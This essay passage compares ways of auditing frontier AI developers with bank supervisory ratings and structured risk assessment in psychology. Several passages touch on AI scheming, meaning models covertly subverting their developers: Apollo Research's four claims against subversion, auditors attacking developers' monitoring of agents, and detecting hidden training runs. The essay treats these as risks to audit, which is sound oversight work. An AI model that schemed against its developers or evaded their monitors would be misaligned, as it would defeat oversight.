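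### Producing evidence and weighing it

In notes on third-party risk assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood, most often returns to the distinction between fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation means establishing something that nobody had established before, as an auditor does by breaking through a monitoring system. Evidence analysis means weighing evidence that someone else produced, as an auditor does when reading a developer's risk report and deciding whether its conclusion follows. Shlegeris finds it odd that people so often lump the two tasks together, as he thinks Brundage and colleagues do.

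Shlegeris suspects that finding facts and assessing overall risk take different skills, and that no organization necessarily has to do both. For example, the people who try to break into a company's computers needn't work for the organization that assesses its overall risk. He also expects that when AI is most dangerous, companies will report most of the relevant facts and outsiders will produce only a small part. Outside fact-finding would then have a smaller role than Cotra's essay might suggest, although she also wants companies to publish far more. Shlegeris credits conversations with Cotra and the researcher Paul Christiano for most of his distinctions, so the two accounts are not independent.

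Either task can follow fixed rules or rest on the assessor's choices:

| | Mostly fixed | Mostly left to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Producing evidence | Giving every model the same set of hacking tasks | Three weeks of attacks on a developer's monitoring |
| Weighing evidence | SaferAI's percentage scores | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a nearly pure example of weighing. It relied only on the company's internal version of that report.

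Producing evidence needs more discretion, at least in deciding where to look, but discretion does less damage there. If an investigator gets an agent past a monitor, the developer's engineers can repeat the attack and see whether it works, whatever they think of the investigator. The danger is that the investigator never tries an attack that would have worked. Readers of a report that lists three holes in a security system can't tell from it whether another investigator would have found ten.

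The psychological research on formulas matters most when an expert weighs evidence, because the expert's personal standards directly affect the verdict. Dawes thought that people were good at choosing which facts mattered but bad at combining them. On that view, an audit should give its experts plenty of freedom to investigate and less freedom in how they combine their findings into a verdict.

It's hard to say what should replace their judgment, though. Shlegeris discusses what an assessor should do when a company withholds information. Making a best guess gives companies a reason to hide bad news, while assuming the worst removes that reason but may produce a score that insiders know to be wrong. The scorecard AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind said they found the scorecard less credible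 as a result. A fixed rule would make assessors consistent, but someone would still have to decide which of these problems is worse.

Shlegeris also distinguishes between whether a developer is handling today's risks and whether it is on track to handle later ones. He expects today's risks to remain inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, which is a reason to look ahead. But looking ahead requires contentious assumptions about how AI will develop, and a rubric would have to build them in.

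Cotra's demand for open evidence partly addresses the risk of one expert reaching an eccentric verdict, because other people can weigh the public facts again. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't mean as an insult, for the alternative, in which a report's conclusion relies on facts that it doesn't state. An assessor who agrees to keep a company's secrets can use them to answer questions that public evidence can't, but readers have to trust the answer.

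### Does a young science need free judgment or rough standards?

Someone could accept all of Cotra's premises and still want standards now, because if developers' claims are too vague to test, outsiders can tell them what to claim. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, meaning covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes, as a minimal starting point, a design based on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims.

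A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence to keep building frontier AI safely. The claims are that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers, that strong evaluations and attempts to provoke the model suggest it has no tendency to do so, that it never tried during internal use, and that someone would detect it if the model reasoned about subversion.

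These claims are more precise than a general assurance of low risk. A single recorded attempt at subversion would refute the third. The second is harder to test because it depends on what counts as a strong evaluation, and Cotra's point about the state of the science still applies to that question. The claims also leave plenty to investigate. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining four areas that closely match the claims. An investigator from METR would probably want to examine much the same areas.

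GovAI, an AI governance research organization, also combines the two approaches in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026). It values embedded assessments partly because they allow more flexible inquiry, but recommends that they cover at least three areas (monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment) and produce detailed reports at least quarterly. It too describes its recommendations as a starting point.

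The best argument for early standards is that companies will keep making decisions while the science matures. Cotra herself writes that many researchers and industry leaders think the risk is urgent enough to warrant slowing down soon. Without agreed criteria, a developer can respond to any worrying discovery by saying that it broke no rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticizes a similar argument for waiting, that governments should not commit to strong policies until they have compelling evidence. Standards can help produce that evidence, for example by requiring every developer to keep complete records of what its agents do. They can also change, as the bank rating system and SaferAI's criteria have.

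Supporters of investigation can reply that a bad criterion may be worse than none, because it gives companies something to optimize and reassures the public even if it measures the wrong thing. Revision can also be slow once regulators and companies have built their routines around a standard, as it was for the bank rating system, and AI changes much faster than banking. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished version of a model shortly before its release, and a standard written in 2024 might well have made those tests the center of every audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

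This reply is a strong argument against a pass mark but a weaker one against record-keeping rules or a list of minimum questions. A pass mark set in the wrong place can lead auditors to certify a dangerous company. A list that omits an important question does less harm if investigators are free to go beyond it. Regulators could already require developers to keep their agents' transcripts and report any attempt at subversion, since neither rule depends on knowing how much misbehavior is safe.

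## The case for judgment inside a fixed process

Supporters of a third position would fix the audit's steps, the areas to cover, the report format and the disclosure rules, but let the auditor choose the methods and interpret the results. A rule that every developer must keep its agents' transcripts works this way, because the auditor is still free to read them and reach any verdict.

Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal of this kind for frontier AI. His coauthors include staff of SaferAI, which scores developers using a formula, and of METR, which investigates them, but only Brundage vouches for every claim in the paper.

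### What the auditor may and may not choose

Under the proposal, every audit would follow the same steps: set the scope, arrange access, gather and analyze evidence, verify the results, watch for later changes and report. Auditors would record their procedures and reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. The company could correct factual errors in a draft at set points, and the auditors would document its objections.

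Within these steps, auditors would decide how to measure a risk, how to draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success or failure. They wouldn't have to accept the tests the company had picked, and they could widen the scope partway through. Suppose an audit covers a developer's public chatbot, and an engineer mentions in an interview that a stronger, unreleased model is running inside the company with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor investigate that model, which a fixed scope would rule out.

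The paper warns that overly rigid standards can turn an audit into a "checkbox exercise" that misses the real risks, while overly loose ones can let companies shop for a lenient auditor and let auditors cut corners. It proposes keeping the goals general and durable and letting the practices change, as US financial auditing does.

It is less clear how much freedom auditors would have. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to apply predefined criteria for sufficient evidence of safety, but they also want auditors to set their own criteria for success. Both are possible if the common criteria are general, such as "the company tested for sabotage under realistic conditions", and the auditor decides which tests and failure rates are acceptable. But they concede that no criteria yet exist that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. The more detailed the criteria, the more the proposal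 would resemble a scoring instrument rather than an expert investigation.

A similar tension arises over preregistration, which means writing down the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a protection against bias, but an auditor who follows up surprises can't preregister everything. Auditors could get most of the benefit of both preregistration and follow-up by reporting the planned tests separately from the ones they added later.

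The paper does propose a rule for interpreting a company's refusal to give access. If the refusal lacks adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide, and an arbitrator should settle disputes. Shlegeris described a similar option, assuming the worst about withheld information, but under the paper's rule a company with a good reason for secrecy could avoid the penalty.

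### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors already tell readers whether they are giving "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI, with cost estimates that they call loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Who audits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; deliberate concealment | One organization or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
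| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy practices; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organizations, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion among several parties | Several accredited auditors, with payment from a source other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
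| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer secretly trains a powerful model. A level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says and would probably never learn of it. A level 2 auditor would interview more people and see some records of the company's computing use, but could still miss a run the company was determined to hide. A level 3 auditor would try to account for all the computing power, so a large secret run should show up as a gap. Level 4 is meant to catch smaller runs too, even if the company has gone to great lengths to hide them.

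Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in early and late 2027 if large investments began soon. They mention embedded auditors as one way to provide the continuous monitoring that the higher levels need. But giving auditors the same access as employees wouldn't be enough for level 3, which also requires several auditors, outside payment and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports.

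An assurance level reflects what the auditor had to assume, not how well the company did, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At level 2, for example, the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. At level 3, the remaining assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A reader who thinks a company would lie to its auditors therefore knows not to rely on a favorable verdict at level 1 or 2.

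The label and its assumptions are standardized, but two teams could audit the same company at level 2, follow every procedure and still disagree about whether its models are safe enough. Choosing the label also takes some judgment for now, since the paper calls its levels preliminary sketches. An audit with deep access to one model but few interviews might not fit any of them. The paper also proposes that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change to the model, its safeguards or how people access it, but there is no consensus yet on which changes are material.

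### Structured professional judgment

Psychologists who assess whether a patient or prisoner will become violent have developed another way to combine rules with discretion, called structured professional judgment. Every assessor considers the same list of risk factors, then uses their own judgment to decide the person's risk level. A purely statistical tool would set the level from the total score.

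One widely used list, the HCR-20, has 20 items covering the person's history, current mental state and future circumstances. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes the usual procedure. The assessor gathers information, notes which factors are present, considers how relevant each is to the person, develops an explanation of the risk, plans how to manage it and communicates a final judgment, typically "low", "moderate" or "high".

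Suppose a patient has few of the listed factors but has described a detailed plan to attack his brother. A formula that only counts factors would rate his risk as low. An assessor using structured judgment could rate it as high, but would have to go through the whole list, which makes them less likely to overlook a factor such as his drinking. Critics object that the assessor still combines the factors informally, the step at which Meehl and Dawes thought experts did worst.

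The evidence on the accuracy of structured judgment is mixed. *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* summarizes earlier research as showing that structured judgment and statistical tools predict violence about equally well, though the freedom in structured judgment may add bias and variability. A 2009 meta-analysis by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon, covering 118 samples of sexual offenders, found structured judgment more accurate than unaided judgment but less accurate than statistical tools.

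There is also better evidence for giving every assessor the same list of factors than for letting them depart from the total score. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments and found that total scores on risk assessment tools predicted offending better than unstructured judgments did. But structured judgment doesn't ask assessors to add up the factors, and Chevalier (2017) observed that studies of structured tools often leave out the assessor's final rating and rarely compare it with the total.

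An AI audit that placed judgment inside a fixed process would require a finding on each of a set list of topics, such as model theft and the monitoring of internal agents, and leave the overall verdict to the auditor. US bank examiners already work much like this. They assess six fixed components, then assign a composite rating without using a formula. But unlike AI auditors, psychologists who assess the risk of violence can check their factors against records of who later became violent. Assessing the risk of violent radicalization may be a closer parallel to AI auditing because attacks are rare. Researchers in that field have largely overlooked or discarded purely statistical tools, according to *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*. But structured judgment tools, like statistical ones, are supposed to use factors with empirical support.

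### Constrained judgment at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises more than 110 banking groups, also limits the use of judgment in the rating itself. Each year it grades a bank's business model, governance, capital and liquidity from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) calls its approach "constrained judgment".

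To grade a bank's level of risk in an area, supervisors first gather data and decide which risks are material. An automated system then produces an anchor score by comparing standard indicators from the bank's regulatory reports with fixed thresholds. Supervisors then study the bank in more depth, using sources such as inspection reports and internal documents. They can raise or lower the score within a set range, but must document their reasons.

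The 2019 edition of the ECB's *Supervisory methodology* lets supervisors improve the anchor score by one point or worsen it by two. On a four-point scale, that has the following effect:

| Anchor score | Final scores allowed | Final scores ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

The range rules out only four of the 16 possible combinations, and none when the anchor is 2. It does prevent the worst leniency, since a bank whose figures earn a 4 can't receive a 1 or a 2. In most other cases, the written reasons and later checks have to constrain judgment.

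Governance is harder to quantify, so supervisors first check whether the bank complies with selected requirements, then assess whether its controls work in practice. According to the 2019 edition, a bank can formally comply with the requirements and still get a high-risk score, because its controls may not work properly or its weakness may lie outside the requirements.

A bank's overall grade starts as the simple average of its four grades. *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements* (Bobeică and Oprică, 2026) examines how supervisors adjusted that average between 2016 and 2024. On average, judgment accounted for 41 percent of the change when banks' overall grades improved and 47 percent when they worsened. These figures understate the role of judgment, because supervisors also use it to set the four grades.

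Supervisors gave some of the four grades more weight than others, whereas the average weights them equally. If a bank's liquidity grade worsens by one point, the average worsens by 0.25. Bobeică and Oprică estimate that supervisors' adjustments typically offset about 0.18 of this, so the overall grade worsens by only about 0.07. Supervisors gave extra weight to credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay, even though it already affects the capital grade. Their adjustments tended to be similar across the euro area.

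But these shared patterns, together with economic conditions and the banks' own figures, explained only about a fifth of the variation in how the adjustments changed from year to year. The rest might reflect detailed knowledge of individual banks, or just noise. Bobeică and Oprică conclude that the ECB needs a second set of reviewers to reduce unwarranted variation.

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, described that second check in her 2025 *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru and Kelly Shue*. A directorate independent of day-to-day supervision compares each proposed outcome with those of similar banks, within and across countries, to find outliers. Buch defends judgment by arguing that financial indicators reflect past conditions. During the pandemic, for example, government support cushioned the economy, so a fixed rule could have made banks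 look more resilient than they were. An expert group also wanted the ECB to give supervisors more room for judgment (ECB, 2023).

The psychological evidence is less encouraging about letting people adjust a computed score. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found only a few studies in which assessors could adjust the score, and the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. This finding may not apply to bank supervisors or AI auditors, who can see much more than a score captures.

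AI auditors would first need a starting score. The ECB can compute one because banks file standard reports, and it regularly tests its indicators and thresholds against later results. AI developers don't file comparable reports. An auditor could start from SaferAI's percentage, but that mostly measures how well a company has written its safety framework. The ECB's lopsided range would help here, since an auditor who found serious problems behind an impressive framework could lower the score by more than an auditor impressed by management could raise it.

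### Is this more than a compromise?

Each version of the third position forbids something that a scoring instrument allows and something that free investigation allows, so the position is more than a compromise between the two.

| Version | Forbidden, though a scoring instrument allows it | Forbidden, though free investigation allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' process | Limiting auditors to the company's chosen tests | Publishing a verdict without stating the assurance level, or omitting a risk without explanation |
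| Structured professional judgment | Treating the sum of the factors as the verdict | Skipping a factor on the list |
| Constrained judgment | Accepting the computed score without a deeper assessment | Moving the score outside the range, or without written reasons |

These restrictions apply to different parts of an assessment, so someone could accept one approach and reject another. Structured professional judgment standardizes what the assessor considers. The ECB also restricts the result. Brundage and colleagues put most of their restrictions on the procedure and the report, and almost none on the verdict.

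A common process should produce better records, which should show why two auditors disagree. Supporters of scoring rules could still object that the investigation otherwise depends on expert judgment. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to measure whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and they suggest that an overseer could have a second auditor redo some audits. Until someone measures this, nobody will know how much consistency a common process produces.

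Someone who shares Cotra's views would have a different complaint, that the public might see too little of the evidence to judge whether the verdict followed from it. Under the proposal, the company's board would get the full report, while the public might get only a standardized summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's word that the summary was fair. Readers would know how much access the auditor had, but might not see much of what the auditor found. An auditor could publish more, and the paper encourages detailed documentation where confidentiality allows, but a summary in the right format would satisfy the rules.

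## How much bank examiners disagree, and what limits on their discretion would do

Nobody has yet measured how often two AI auditors would reach the same verdict. US bank examiners also combine set topics with their own judgment, and economists have measured how much their verdicts depend on the examiner. The most detailed study, by Agarwal and colleagues, uses confidential ratings from Federal Reserve records. It circulated in 2024 as "Noisy Experts?". The revised version, "Weighted Noise", keeps the main conclusions but also compares examiners who rated the same bank at the same time, and compares examiners with machine learning. Its sample is slightly larger, with 2,407 lead examiners and 14,679 examinations.

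### How rotation reveals noise

The simplest test would be to send two examiners to every bank and compare their ratings. Regulators seldom do this, so Agarwal and colleagues used rotation instead. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, and each agency rotates its lead examiners among the banks in its region as far as workloads allow. Over the years, examiners in the same state should get banks of similar quality. If one still gives worse ratings than the others, the difference probably comes from the examiner.

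This only works if agencies don't send their toughest examiners to the weakest banks. Agarwal and colleagues checked by comparing each examiner's toughness at other banks with the condition of the bank they were about to examine. They found no relationship between that toughness and the bank's capital, profits or overdue loans, or how its existing loans performed over the next few months. They left out banks where examiners showed no sign of rotating, and the largest US banks, where examiners don't rotate regularly. The remaining banks held about $6.5 trillion, or roughly a third of the industry's assets, though the median bank had $184 million.

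The researchers also predicted each rating, as a benchmark, from figures in the bank's quarterly filings, such as its capital, profits, loan growth and overdue loans, and adjusted for the state and the date. The prediction is the rating an average examiner would give a bank with those figures, which isn't necessarily the right one. The residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. If the predicted rating is 2.2 and the examiner gives a 3, the residual is +0.8.

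An examiner's residuals can be averaged in two ways. Directional discretion keeps the plus and minus signs, so it measures whether the examiner is generally tough or lenient. Absolute discretion ignores the signs and measures how far the examiner's ratings stray from the predictions in either direction. Two invented examiners illustrate the difference:

| Examiner | Residuals at four banks | Directional discretion | Absolute discretion |
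|---|---|---|---|
| Always tough | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hard to predict | +0.6, −0.6, +0.6, −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first examiner is almost certainly adding noise, because rotation makes it unlikely that all those banks were worse than they looked. The second might be erratic, or very good at noticing things that aren't in the filings.

The economist Rafael Repullo, who discussed the revised paper at a European Central Bank conference, makes this problem precise. Repullo (2025), in *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise*, imagines an examiner who makes the best possible use of hard information X (the filings) and soft information S, both on a standard scale, and gives the rating

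R = βX + δS

An outsider who sees only the filings has to guess the soft information from them. The best guess is ρX, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The examiner's rating therefore differs from the outsider's prediction by

δ(S − ρX)

This gap is the part of the soft information that the filings couldn't predict, multiplied by that information's importance. The gap averages zero over many banks, but its absolute size doesn't, so even a perfect examiner would have some absolute discretion. Repullo concludes that the researchers can't cleanly separate soft information from noise, because soft information is itself a noisy signal of a bank's health. His objection is weaker for directional discretion, which should be close to zero for an examiner who responds only to surprises.

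Residuals can also contain errors in the prediction. Tomy (2026), an accounting researcher at the University of Chicago, points out in a discussion of two related studies that a residual picks up any relevant variable the model omits. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with a more flexible model that included squared terms and interactions between the variables. The form of the model is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but an omitted variable still could.

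### How much depends on the examiner

In the 2024 version, examiners' toughness, or directional discretion, had a standard deviation of 0.16 rating points. Some of that variation was luck, since the average lead examiner had only six examinations in the sample and might have drawn a few unusual banks. Correcting for luck reduced the standard deviation to 0.135, about a fifth of the standard deviation of all ratings. Federal examiners were slightly tougher than state examiners, but toughness varied almost as much within each group as across the whole sample.

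Absolute discretion, the gap between an examiner's rating and the one predicted from the bank's figures, averaged 0.12 points, according to the paper's introduction. The average was 0.24 before the predictions were rounded to whole numbers. Examiners can give only whole numbers, so without rounding, one who gives a 2 when the prediction is 2.3 seems to have used discretion even if she followed the figures exactly. An average of 0.12 means that about one in eight ratings differed from the predicted grade, assuming hardly any were two grades off.

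Even averages this small can matter a lot to a bank on the border between 2 and 3. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a million examinations of banks that deserved a 2. They gave each bank a hidden score between 2 and 3, added a random amount for the examiner's toughness, and dropped the decimals. Because of who examined them, 4.2 percent of the simulated banks got a 3 or worse, and 5.0 percent got a 1. For banks that drew an examiner from the toughest quarter, the chance of a 3 or worse was 13.7 percent.

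Nearly all this risk falls on banks near a border. On the same assumptions, a bank with a hidden score of 2.9 has about a 23 percent chance of getting a 3, while one at 2.5 has about one chance in 10,000.

In the actual data, 6.7 percent of banks rated 2 were rated 3 at their next examination. Agarwal and colleagues compare this with the 4.2 percent in their simulation and suggest that most rating changes could come from a change of examiner rather than a change in the bank. That is probably too strong, because the simulation assumes that an examiner's toughness carries over fully from one bank to the next, and another of their results suggests that it doesn't. When an examiner's ratings elsewhere had been a full point tougher than predicted, the current bank's rating was only 0.19 points worse.

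However, the simulation includes only consistent differences in how tough examiners are, and leaves out every other kind of noise. Examiners who had just given one bank a bad rating were more likely to give the next bank one too, even though the two banks' conditions were generally unrelated. Examiners who had led more examinations strayed at least as far from the predictions as newer ones.

The revised version has more direct evidence, from a smaller set of cases in which a state and a federal agency examined the same bank at the same time and issued separate reports. According to Repullo, the two agencies gave different overall ratings in 28 percent of these cases and different management ratings in 31 percent. This is much closer to a test that sends two examiners to one bank. But concurrent examinations are unusual enough that the 2024 version excluded them, and some of the disagreement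 comes from differences between the agencies. The 28 percent also includes every difference in grade, whereas the simulation's 4.2 percent includes only healthy banks that fell into the unhealthy range.

### What a tougher examiner does to a bank

Banks with bad ratings were usually in worse shape already, so comparing them with well-rated banks wouldn't isolate the effect of the rating. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used only the part of each rating that they could predict from the examiner's record at other banks. A rating one point worse for that reason raised a bank's Tier 1 capital ratio, a measure of its cushion against losses, by 1.79 percentage points within a year and cut its loan growth by 9.68 percentage points. The estimated effects were about as large two and three years later, but less certain.

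Few examiners are a full point tougher than their colleagues. If an examiner adds 0.135 points on average, the same estimates imply about 0.24 percentage points more capital and 1.3 percentage points less loan growth. These effects are modest for one bank, but they are unrelated to the bank's own condition.

Banks also seem to respond to unpredictable examiners before anyone examines them. In states where examiners had recently departed further from the predicted ratings, banks held more capital and expanded their lending more slowly than similar banks elsewhere. Repullo sees a possible benefit, since unpredictability encourages prudence. Buch agrees that more cautious banks might be desirable, and adds that calling judgment a distortion requires some view of what outcome society wants.

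Agarwal and colleagues offer a simple model of the cost. Suppose that each bank has a correct rating, and that an examiner's rating misses it by b + e, where b is the average bias of all examiners and e is the individual examiner's error. If the cost of a mistake grows with its square, the expected cost is

b² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the individual errors, or the noise. Someone who thinks regulators are too strict and someone who thinks they are too lenient disagree about b, but both should want less noise. This assumes that errors in both directions are equally costly. If letting a dangerous bank carry on is much worse than restraining a safe one, a little unpredictability might be worth having. The same could be true of AI developers, although a company that can't predict what its auditors will want may also see little point in preparing.

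### Two examiners, the same grades, different verdicts

Examiners may disagree about a bank's overall rating because they disagree about the components or because they weigh them differently. Agarwal and colleagues had both the component ratings and the overall rating, so they could examine both explanations. They estimated that examiners gave management 49 percent of the weight on average, followed by assets with 15 percent, capital with 12 and earnings with 11. After the financial crisis, the weight on management rose to 56 percent.

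Management is also among the hardest components to predict from a bank's filings. Examiners have to judge, for example, how well the bank's directors respond to risks and whether one person dominates decisions. By weighting management so heavily, examiners give their most subjective grade the most influence on the result. The revised paper adds that they treat even relatively objective components as partly subjective.

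Some examiners may form an overall impression of the bank first and then choose a management grade to match, so the 49 percent may not mean that they consciously give management half the weight. The researchers also acknowledge that their estimates are true average weights only if examiners don't vary the weights with the grades, for example by giving management more weight when its grade is bad.

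Weights can cause disagreement even when there is none about the components. Suppose two examiners both give a bank a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. If w is the weight on management, the composite is

3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w

Two examiners can give a bank the same component grades but different overall ratings. One puts 60 percent of the weight on management and gets 2.6, which rounds to 3. The other puts 30 percent on it and gets 2.3, which rounds to 2. The bank faces much closer supervision with a 3 than with a 2. Silicon Valley Bank had these component grades before it collapsed. An examiner who gave management the average weight of 49 percent would have arrived at 2.49, just below the cutoff for rounding to the 3 that the bank actually got.

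The same thing could happen in an audit of an AI developer. In this invented example, two auditors agree on every area, using the bank examiners' scale, on which 1 is best:

| Area | Grade from both auditors | First auditor's weight | Second auditor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 2 | 10% | 30% |
| Protection of models from theft | 4 | 40% | 10% |
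| Monitoring of internal agents | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| How executives make decisions | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| **Overall grade** | | **3.0** | **2.0** |

The first auditor worries most about a foreign government stealing a model or an agent acting against the company, while the second worries most about customers misusing the models on sale. Both views are reasonable, and better evidence about this developer wouldn't make the auditors agree, because they already accept the same evidence. If a rating of 3 triggered restrictions, whether the developer faced them would depend on which auditor it got.

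AI auditors might well disagree more than bank examiners do about how much weight to give each grade. Bank examiners get at least a year of training on the job, have worked as examiners for 14 years on average, and have seen many banks get into trouble. AI experts have no comparable record to use in judging which danger deserves the most weight. Auditors could agree on the weights before they start, or publish only the separate grades and let readers combine them. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a developer would still need some rule for combining the grades.

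### Does discretion make ratings more accurate?

Discretion may be worth some inconsistency between examiners if it helps them predict problems at a bank. This is difficult to test because a bad rating makes a bank more careful. If the bank then avoids the problems, the examiner's prediction looks wrong even though the warning was justified.

Agarwal and colleagues got around this by looking at loans that each bank had made before the examination, since a new rating can hardly change whether those borrowers pay on time. They compared the share of troubled loans in the quarter before the rating with the share in the quarter after it. They also looked at the bank's next rating, usually a year later. A bad rating from a tougher examiner tends to improve a bank's next one, so if banks with unexpectedly bad ratings still do badly next time, the first examiner probably noticed a real problem.

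Discretion helped on both tests. When examiners gave a bank a worse rating than its figures predicted, more of its existing loans went bad and its next rating tended to be worse. Beyhaghi and colleagues likewise conclude that the part of ratings that public data can't explain "is not noise".

But when Agarwal and colleagues divided examiners into three groups by absolute discretion, the residuals of the group that used the most didn't predict the same outcomes better than those of the other groups. They concluded that this group added noise without adding predictive power. Repullo thinks they should tone this down because the differences between groups were only marginally significant. Another reason for caution is that if each point of deviation is equally informative in every group, examiners who deviate further supply more information as well as more noise.

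### Testing a limit on the weights

To find out whether limits would help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the actual composite ratings with two alternatives:

| Rating | How it is formed | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The examiner combines the six component grades freely | Component grades and weights |
| Predicted | A formula uses only the bank's filings, the state and the date | None in the individual case |
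| Reweighted | A formula combines the examiner's six component grades | Component grades only |

For the reweighted rating, they calculated which weights best predicted a bank's composite rating a year later from its current component grades. The resulting weights differed most from the examiners' own on management:

| Component | Examiners' average weight | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12% | 12% |
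| Assets | 15% | 20% |
| Management | 49% | 29% |
| Earnings | 11% | 13% |
| Liquidity and market risk together | 13% | 26% |

They rounded both alternatives to whole numbers so that neither benefited from finer grades. Then they tested how well each rating identified three groups of banks: those that would get a 3 or worse next time and, for each of two measures of troubled loans, the tenth of banks with the largest increase. In effect, they took one bank that got into trouble and one that didn't, and checked how often the troubled one had the worse rating. They also measured how far each rating's predictions were from the outcomes.

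The examiners' actual ratings beat the predicted ratings. The reweighted ratings were slightly better than the actual ones at predicting troubled loans, but worse at predicting the next rating. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the comparison on the next rating is unfair, because the next examiner can see the previous composite rating and may stay close to it.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers built the predicted rating to imitate the average examiner. A formula built to forecast troubled loans would have been a harder test. In 2024 they chose not to compare examiners with machine learning because the technology was improving so fast that the result would soon be out of date. They made that comparison in the revised version, and the algorithms did better on narrowly defined forecasts but didn't reproduce the supervisors' overall assessments. A bank regulator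 could therefore use an algorithm to forecast overdue loans and still want an examiner to consider risks that no single forecast covers.

The evidence for limiting the weights is better. The formula's weights were fitted to predict the next rating, so its success with loans doesn't just come from fitting the loan data. Examiners also still judge each component, including management, and the formula takes over only the weighting, which Dawes thought experts did badly. The improvement was small, but even a formula that predicted only as well as the examiners would at least treat equal grades equally.

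However, loan performance over a few months is a narrow test. Silicon Valley Bank failed because its bonds lost value as interest rates rose and its depositors withdrew their money, which a measure of overdue loans wouldn't capture. With 29 percent of the weight on management, its composite would have been 2.29, which rounds to a healthy 2. Agarwal and colleagues themselves cite this bank as a case where the freedom to weigh management heavily was useful. This suggests that a formula should allow for exceptions, although one case doesn't outweigh thousands of examinations. Regulators could let examiners adjust the result within a set range, as the European Central Bank does with its computed scores.

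The study's results are averages over a long period that included a financial crisis and the start of a pandemic. Buch would also like to know whether judgment is more valuable in turbulent times than in calm ones. For AI auditors, this is an important gap in the evidence, because what they audit changes every few months.

### The 2026 proposal to give management less weight

US regulators have been trying to reduce the influence of the management rating. American Banker's *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate* describes a House hearing at which Republican members and banking industry witnesses called for curtailing or even eliminating the management component. On May 19, 2026, the FFIEC proposed keeping the component but ending the "special consideration" that examiners give it when they choose the composite rating. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the purpose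 was to make supervisors take a more balanced approach to all six components.

The proposal would also give examiners fewer grounds for rating a bank's management poorly. Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026) says it would emphasize material financial risks over concerns about policies, procedures and documentation. It would also drop factors such as management succession plans and responsiveness to auditors, according to Bank Director's *Examiners will dial back on management in ratings revamp*. Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026) says the penalties for a bad rating would stay the same.

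The FFIEC finalized its revision on December 4, but the agencies still have to adopt it. Newsroom America reports that Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, expects his agency to issue its own proposal shortly.

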